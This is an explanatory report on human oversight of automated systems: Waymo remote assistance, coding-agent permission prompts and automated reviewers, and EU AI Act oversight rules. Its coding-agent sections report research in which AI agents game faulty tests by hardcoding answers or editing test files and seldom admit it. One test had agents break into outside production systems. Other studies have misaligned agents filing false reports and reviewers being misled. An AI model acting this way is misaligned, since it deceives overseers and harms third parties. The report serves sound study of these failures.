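A worker who takes over a chat from Alibaba's AI agent finishes the job, but a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, still does the driving when it calls on a person. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had more than 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities in February 2026. When the software in a car is uncertain about something on the road, it can send a question to a remote assistant, a person at a screen who may be on another continent.

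Robotaxis reverse the usual roles, in that a remote person gives advice the software can reject, whereas a doctor or a judge can reject what the software proposes. Much of the public information about this arrangement comes from letters that Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about their remote staff.

### What the assistant can and cannot do

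Waymo's letter and an earlier explainer, Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), describe the process:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as traffic cones that do not clearly show which lane is closed, and sends a question. It may do this even if it could confidently proceed.
2. The system passes the question to a free assistant who is certified for that type of request.
3. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
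4. The assistant answers the question. In harder cases, the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.
5. The car follows the advice, delays it or rejects it, and the assistant moves on to the next request.

A Waymo car keeps control throughout and often resolves the problem before the remote assistant replies. Assistants cannot steer or brake. The one partial exception is a tool that lets them prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla's remote staff, however, can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

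Waymo's assistants also do not watch cars continuously, so they usually help only if a car sends a request. When a car is confidently wrong, nothing prompts a request. The on-request version of AI Consult in Kenya has the same limitation.

Waymo says its cars reject suggested paths that are unsafe. In one example, a car waits before following a path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car can check a path with its own sensors. It is less able to check a remote human's answer to a factual question, because it asked when it was unsure of the facts.

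According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and the American centres, and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look and respond.

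Waymo measures its remote assistants by speed and correctness, and suspends those who make a mistake until they have retrained. But it does not publish how often cars ask for help or how often the answer changes what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, found that none would say how often their staff step in.

### The San Francisco blackout

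On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still while they waited.

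In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops during the blackout that lasted two minutes or more and in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone had to fetch the car. The figure counts stops, though several accounts describe over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area, an average of about two long stops per car.

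Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In January, its representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

City officials described those instances at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

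Emergency crews can escalate through a separate Waymo telephone hotline. The city's staff called it 31 times during the blackout, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had delayed the hotline too, so the backup channel failed along with the main one.

The hotline can work well when a single car is in the way. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A police officer got into the car and, with Waymo's help, drove it into a nearby garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

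Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. A company whose cars work well can still have this kind of failure because of how queues build up.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose 50 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. (These numbers are invented.) On a normal day 80 requests arrive each minute, and few cars wait long. Then a blackout raises the number to 150. The queue grows by 50 a minute, so after ten minutes 500 requests are waiting. A new request then waits five minutes while the assistants answer those 500.

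In the table, the power comes back after 20 minutes and requests return to 80 a minute.

| Minutes since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 20 (power returns) | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| 45 | 500 | 5 minutes |
| 70 | 0 | None |

A 20-minute surge causes delays for 70 minutes, because the assistants can spare only 20 answers a minute to clear the backlog. An average response time of a few seconds, measured over a normal month, would not reveal this risk.

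Each request also delays every request behind it. During a surge, one that joins the queue at minute 4 takes 0.6 seconds of the assistants' combined time. About 6,400 more requests arrive before the queue clears, and each waits that much longer. This adds up to roughly an hour of extra waiting, even if the car sent the original request only as a precaution. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

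The real backlog may have grown faster or slower than in this simple model. Cars that resolve their own requests can shorten the queue, but stopped cars can block others, which may then need help too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that images from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately. Smith adds that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

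The handover rule for breast screening treated a radiologist's time as a fixed cost. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, replace that cost with a queue. In their mathematical model, the AI gives each case a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. They prove that the threshold should rise as the backlog grows, so that the AI decides more cases alone and people see only the riskiest. But if the AI becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall.

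A blackout gives reasons to both raise and lower the threshold, because the cars' confidence in their decisions falls just when the queue is longest. Wang and Rachev also show that, beyond a certain load, no threshold can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing indefinitely. A company in that position needs more staff or fewer requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people or take cars out of service.

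### Stopping as the default action

During the blackout, cars that got no answer often stayed where they were by default. This is cautious for one car on a quiet street, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone and holds up only a few drivers. But hundreds of cars doing the same can block junctions across a city and keep ambulances from reaching patients, a danger that testing one car at a time would not reveal.

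Waymo's letter describes a better default for a lost connection: the car drives on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But in the blackout, the problem was slow answers. Aurora says its self-driving trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant does not respond "for whatever reason". That covers slow answers too, although hundreds of cars doing the same in a city centre could soon run out of places to park.

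The car could also stop waiting and decide for itself. Suppose that crossing a dark junction has an expected harm of 2 units without confirmation and 1 unit with it, and that each minute spent blocking the junction adds 0.5 units. Asking is then worthwhile only if the answer arrives within two minutes. Four minutes into the invented blackout, the wait for an answer reaches two minutes, and from then on the cars should cross without asking.

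Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that the company can now inform its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Reducing requests in this way helps more reliably than hiring people who would be idle on most days. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first. It said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but not how many people it had added.

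Whether the cars are less safe without the confirmations depends on how often assistants had stopped them from making mistakes, which Waymo has not published. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told the hearing that the 7,000 crossings took place without incident. That suggests that removing the confirmations reduces safety only slightly, but assistants had presumably confirmed some of those crossings.

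The new outage message also solves only the problem of dark traffic signals. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the phone network and fill the streets with debris, so cars might need remote help with many more kinds of problems and have no way to request it.

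### Austin: a quick answer that was wrong

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026.

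At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo with nobody inside, coming the other way, correctly stopped. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed, and nobody was hurt.

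In this case, the car could ask a remote human, asked at the right moment and got an answer without a long delay. The decision still became worse, because the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited.

Markey's office sees the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. That is fair, but the assurance may never have covered this kind of mistake. If the lane beside the bus was clear, driving along it would not have appeared to risk a collision, so the car may have had no reason to reject the advice.

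The office also asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the assistants with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. Four other drivers passed the bus as if its signals were off, which may have misled the assistant. The Safety Board has not yet said why the assistant answered "No".

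### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that the vehicle was an ordinary bus or a school bus with its lights off. If the assistant could answer only yes or no, "No" could also have meant that the lights were hard to see. A "can't tell" option would let the car stay where it was.

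The question also left out how the car would use the answer. A wrong "No" could kill a child, but the car would only wait a little longer than necessary if the assistant wrongly answered "Yes". Asking "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" would have made the consequences clearer and directed the assistant's attention to the stop arms and the children.

Moving when the car should stay can do far more harm than staying when it could move, so the car should need stronger evidence to move than to stay. A single "No" may be weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose cars stop and ask about 1,000 buses. The signals are active on 900 of them, since the cars had some reason to stop, and assistants are wrong 2% of the time. They will wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 and correctly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, or about 16%,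 compared with 2% of all answers.

A second assistant could check each "No" before the car moves. This helps less if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

| Evidence required before the car passes the bus | Approvals to pass | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant answers "No" | 116 | 18 (16%) |
| Two answer "No", and their errors are unrelated | 96 | 0.4 (0.4%) |
| Two answer "No", and half of the errors come from pictures that would mislead anyone | 106 | 9 (9%) |

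A second check would therefore probably have helped in Austin if the first assistant had been careless, but not if the cameras gave a poor view of the bus. The second person should not see the first answer. Only the 116 "No" answers would need checking, which would add about 12% to the requests about school buses. In a surge like the one in San Francisco, even that could lengthen the queue, but a car behind a school bus can safely wait longer than one in the middle of a junction.

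Waymo could also ask for a reason, but only for answers that let the car move. The assistant might have to choose between "not a school bus" and "lights off and arms folded", or mark the folded stop arm on the picture. An assistant who had to find the arm would probably have noticed that it was out. Giving a reason would take a few seconds, and auditors could compare it with the video.

The car itself could provide a second check without taking up anyone's time. After a "No", it could keep looking for flashing lights and an extended arm as it moved off, and stop again if it detected either. This would catch some errors caused by a brief or blocked view.

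### Recalls, investigations and rules

Before January, Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the problem to an August 2025 software release. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road because the software determined that they were in the bus's way. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and formally recalled them in December.

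That correction could not prevent the January incident, in which the car moved after a human gave it a wrong answer. It may not have fully fixed the software problem either. The Austin school district reported five incidents in November after an earlier update, according to *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

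Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. The regulator will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It should separately count those in which an assistant gave a wrong answer, because they need a different remedy, such as better questions or a second check. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) reports that the company has also had to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into construction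 zones.

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company points to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, compared with at least two dozen by Waymo. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January also had human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. The Safety Board expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, so its conclusions and recommendations are likely in 2027.

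No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States, and Markey's office wants one. Its report discusses signal delays and where assistants work at length, but neither incident resulted from a quarter-second delay. A standard that addressed these incidents would cover how long a car may block a road while it waits for an answer, how many simultaneous requests a company must be able to handle, and how often its assistants are wrong.

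California has set one such limit in a state law, AB 1777, which requires robotaxi companies from July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law would have applied to the city employee who waited 53 minutes, but it doesn't cover the requests that cars send to remote staff. A company could comply by moving staff from those requests to the phones, which would leave more cars stopped in the road and give emergency crews more reason to call.

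Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Waymo could measure this by replaying a random sample of past requests. For each one, reviewers would judge from the video whether the car did better after the assistant's answer than it would have done alone. Waymo already records every request and checks samples of its assistants' work, so it has most of the material it needs.

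## Coding agents: approval prompts and a tool for reporting faults

A coding agent writes, runs and corrects programs, and may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. Some of those steps could delete files or send private data to the wrong place, so developers usually make the agent get a person's permission for certain actions. The agent often has to ask even when it is sure, unlike a Waymo car, which asks a remote assistant for help when it is unsure.

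With Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, work can stop in three ways:

- Permission prompt: a rule makes the agent stop before an action. The prompt shows what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options, as Anthropic explains in its documentation.
- Question: the agent itself decides to stop, for example because the instructions are vague.
- Interruption: the user stops the agent while it is working.

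OpenAI's agent Codex can act freely inside a "sandbox", a closed-off part of the computer, and usually needs permission only for actions that reach outside it. According to *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

### How often users approve, interrupt and get asked

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

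Anthropic thinks beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, users stopped the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

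On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. A useful escalation channel should produce more questions on harder tasks, but Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified both the tasks and the reasons for stopping.

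In software that customers built on Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be right, but an approval rate, like an override rate, does not measure how good the decisions are. If 1% of requested commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, a higher rate than that of real users.

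Users say no much more often when the agent presents a plan for a piece of work. They reject 39% of plans, which shows that they do read some of what the agent shows them. The rejection rate doesn't measure quality either, because a developer may reject a sound plan just to change a detail.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", a feature in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The table is derived from the published totals.

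| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, the check would have caught 937 dangerous commands and the testers would have caught only six more.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Developers protecting their own files might check more carefully. But even if they caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly three-quarters.

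Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alert fatigue. The evidence is somewhat better than for the drug alerts, because overriding a drug alert could make it reappear. Still, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

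### Letting another AI review the requests

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the automated check unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the ordinary approval prompts return. The user therefore defers to the automated check on most actions and decides only when the agent cannot make progress.

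OpenAI has built a similar feature. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company shows how few cases are left for people:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewing agent approved | 713 |
| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
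| Reviewing agent refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under the old arrangement, 720 of these actions would have interrupted someone. The reviewing agent approved 99% of them, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, yet in tests it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything and still be good at catching dangerous actions. The 99% also suggests that the reviewing agent rarely blocks harmless work, which Anthropic's planted-command study did not measure.

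Both companies were testing their own products. Trębacz and colleagues say that their reviewer does not guarantee security, that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that Anthropic's check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

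Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the users or their tasks.

### An experiment with faulty tests

A permission prompt can stop a bad action, but it doesn't help an agent whose task is impossible as written. Programmers usually check an agent's work with automatic tests, and sometimes the tests are wrong. The agent can then report the fault, give up, or cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

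*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI security test in which agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. The agents looked for other ways to succeed instead of reporting the problem, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

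Gomez tested whether a safe exit would help, using nine programming-contest problems with known faults in their tests. One problem allows any pair of numbers with a certain mathematical property, but its test accepted only the pairs its writers happened to choose. One of those pairs contained the date of the contest, which no correct method would produce.

Eight AI models worked on the problems under four arrangements, which combined two measures in every possible way (a "2 × 2 design"):

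- A reporting tool. The agent could send a report to a human reviewer, stating the type of problem, its assessment, what it had tried and what the reviewer should do.
- A written policy. A document in the agent's workspace defined cheating and prohibited it.

Each model tried each problem five times under each arrangement, for a total of 360 runs per arrangement. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent wrote expected answers into its program instead of computing them, or changed the test files. Because the tests were faulty, separate programs checked whether each solution was correct. Claude Fable 5, one of the eight models, wrote the main set of these programs. A model from another company wrote its own versions from the problem statements alone, and the two sets never differed on what counted as a correct answer.

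| Arrangement | Cheating | Problems solved | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 50.6% | |
| Tool only | 15.0% | 53.6% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 53.1% | |
| Both | 5.3% | 52.5% | 26.4% |

With both measures, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. The share of problems solved did not change detectably, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.2. Cost did not change noticeably either.

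The policy reduced cheating more than the tool did. It cut cheating by 59% without the tool and by 65% with it, while the tool cut cheating by 36% without the policy and by 46% with it. Their combined effect was about what one would expect if they worked independently. The policy also made agents use the tool more.

### How much the tool itself reduced cheating

Agents that had the tool also read in their instructions that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez acknowledges that this mixes the effect of having a channel with the effect of being told what to do. In a fifth arrangement, agents had neither the tool nor the policy document, only a short instruction not to cheat, and they cheated in 16.9% of runs. That is close to the 15.0% with the tool alone, and the difference could easily be chance, so the tool may have worked mainly because it came with a warning against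 cheating.

Adding the tool to the policy lowered cheating from 35 runs to 19, but this depends on what counts as cheating. In many runs, the agent changed the test files and also submitted a correct solution. It had broken the rules, usually without saying so, but it had not passed off a wrong answer. Leaving those runs out gives these rates:

| Arrangement | Cheating, all cases | Cheating, without runs where the solution was correct despite changed tests |
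|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Tool only | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% |

On the narrower count, adding the tool to the policy reduced the number of cases by only four in 360 runs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The instructions also differed slightly, since agents with only the policy were told not to complete a task that conflicted with it, while agents with both were told to escalate such a task.

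Google's two Gemini models account for all the cheating that remained with both measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 55.6% of runs with neither measure and 24.4% with both. It also filed more reports than any other model, so frequent use of the channel did not mean that cheating had stopped. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated in 24.4% of runs with neither measure, 28.9% with the tool alone, 31.1% with the policy alone and 17.8% with both. With only 45 runs per arrangement, these differences could be due to chance. Its rate doubled to 48.9% under the short instruction not to cheat, and that increase is harder to attribute to chance. A company would have to test such measures on the model it uses.

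The evidence is also limited to nine problems from one contest site. Without either measure, the cheating rate ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Because runs on the same problem resemble one another, Gomez calculates that 360 runs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones for some comparisons. In the most cautious of three analyses, the odds of cheating were still 5.6 times as high with neither measure as with both (95% interval 2.1 to 14.6). Using both measures very probably reduces cheating on problems like these, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

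Gomez's selection of models may slightly exaggerate that effect. Gomez first tested fourteen models with neither measure in place and kept only those that cheated in at least 8% of runs. Most of these first runs also served as the baseline, so a model that happened to cheat unusually often in them was more likely to enter the comparison and then appear to improve.

An earlier study, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. When agents could flag the task for a person and stop, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The reductions for the OpenAI models were larger than those Gomez found for the tool alone, and the effect again depended heavily on the model.

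### What the reports contained

The stronger argument for the tool is that people learned about faults from its reports. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault. For comparison, Gomez had another model search each agent's visible reasoning and code comments for complaints about the tests. When the model found a complaint, it matched the real fault in 85.8% of cases.

In the 720 runs with the tool, monitoring identified the real fault in 275, or 38.2%. Reports identified it in another 73, raising the share to 48.3%. Roughly half of the accurate reports identified a fault that monitoring had missed. Neither method found the fault in the other 372 runs. Many of these were runs on one of the nine problems, because its fault lay in tests that the agents could not see.

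Agents often noticed a fault without telling anyone. Across all 1,800 runs, monitoring found concerns about the tests in 44%, but agents mentioned such a concern in their submitted answers in only 12%, although nothing prevented them from doing so. Agents changed the test files in 95 runs under the four main arrangements and admitted this in their answers in only three.

The four required fields may have made the reports more useful than the agents' scattered remarks. In one run on the problem with the contest date, Claude Fable 5 explained why the test was wrong, described how it had checked its solution, and proposed a test that would accept any valid answer. A developer can verify each of those statements, which was not true of many of the reasons doctors and demand planners recorded.

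However, the experiment could not show how often agents report faults that don't exist, because Gomez ran the nine problems with sound tests only without the tool. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 ordinary tasks have faulty tests, and that agents report 26% of those but also 2% of the sound ones. The developer would receive 26 correct reports and 198 false ones. Accuracy could therefore fall from 99% on tasks that are all faulty to 12% in daily work, and people who get mostly false reports will probably stop reading them.

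Nobody acted on the reports during the experiment either. The tool only returned a message that the report was in the queue for a human reviewer and that the agent need not try further. The results therefore show what agents do when they can report faults, but not whether the people who receive the reports would repair the tests.

### Agents that carry on when they are stuck

According to Gomez's summary, *Agentic abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that could not be resolved. Most models stopped in fewer than half of the cases where they should have, and they stopped as soon as the evidence justified it even less often.

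In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should give up. They added obstacles to 102 solvable programming tasks, such as making the program's files read-only so the agent could not save its correction. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what an agent had to observe before it could know that it needed outside help. They ran eight models with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person, allowing up to 80 steps per task.

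Without the tool, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, on average after seven or eight steps. They then made an average of about 39 more attempts to act, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Agents could have ended a run honestly at any time by submitting their work as unverified. With the tool, they made an average of 17.5 further attempts, and only 6.7% of runs reached the limit. The share of runs in which an agent tried something unsafe after it had enough evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%.

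As in Gomez's experiment, the tool came with instructions to use it, so the effect is that of the tool and the instructions together. This study also included obstacles that went away if the agent tried again, which makes it possible to count needless escalations. There were ten in about 1,600 such runs. Nine came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on these tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. That model had never run out of steps without the tool, so it had less to gain from it.

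Qwen3-Coder 30B, a smaller open model, had the opposite problem and used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help. Chen and colleagues then added a simple program that recognised the pattern of failures and reminded the agent to consider what it could still do. In a separate set of tasks, the model escalated in 42.5% of blocked runs with the program, up from 16.3% without it. When it escalated in these tasks, a script removed the obstacle so that it could continue. The share of blocked tasks that it solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

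This is the only coding-agent result here that shows escalation leading to a better outcome. However, help always arrived immediately, unlike in the San Francisco blackout. A developer who didn't see the request until the next morning would save the agent less time.

The person also needs to know what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the requests for help with the names of the models that wrote them hidden, and judged 74.1% sufficient for someone to act on immediately. Nearly all explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had finished or checked. A company could fix much of this by adding a field to the form for completed work and checks. Models that escalated more did not necessarily write better requests. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its requests were sufficient, compared with 86.9% for Qwen3-Coder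 30B, which rarely escalated.

### False reports among competing agents

The agents in Gomez's experiment worked alone and had nothing to gain from a false report. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated situations in which agents could gain from false reports. Groups of agents competed to market products on social media, to attract users to chatbots, or to catch fish from a shared lake. Each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and at first any report removed its target from the competition.

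Half of the agents were misaligned, meaning they tended to pursue harmful or dishonest ends. In one version, the researchers had trained them on bad advice and insecure code that were unrelated to the simulations. These agents still filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot competitions, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing a rival that overfished left more fish for the other agents.

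Checking each report with a small language model before acting on it helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of misaligned agent. But a dishonest agent whose report failed the check could file another. Removing any agent whose report failed discouraged this, but also punished honest agents for occasional mistakes.

The most consistent method gave each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

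**reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty)**

Each false report adds more to an agent's penalty than the one before. If the first adds 3, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A new agent starts with a score of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, which falls to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, after one false report and to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17, after two. The system checks a target only when the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 0.67. One report from a new agent is enough, but two agents with one false report each would both have to report the target. An honest agent can earn back the influence it loses through a mistake, but an agent that keeps filing false reports is soon ignored.

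This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, although no method was best in all of them. The simulations classed each agent as either good or bad and made half of them bad, which is probably far more than a company would encounter. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a clever agent might try to deceive the model that checks the reports, but they did not test this.

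## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to make override possible

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how much of a coding agent's work a person should review. The European Union has made part of that decision by law for some other systems. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires that people be able to oversee any AI system it classes as high-risk.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that is part of a product under one of those laws can be high-risk if a fault would endanger people. The human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) uses what looks like one example of each, a system that grants aid to families (Annex III) and a smart insulin pump (Annex I).

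Poland's scoring of the unemployed would probably have counted as high-risk, and so would most breast-screening software. Sales forecasts and ordinary customer service chats normally would not. The Act's oversight rules do not apply directly to cars, which come under separate vehicle laws, so the EU would have to regulate a robotaxi's remote assistants through those laws.

### What the overseer must be able to do

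The oversight rules are in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces in full. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
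- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The words "safe state" matter for a product like the insulin pump because a patient may be harmed if the pump simply stops. All five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to decide how fully to provide them.

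Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty to escalate falls on the organisation rather than the individual operator.

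### The two-person check

Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

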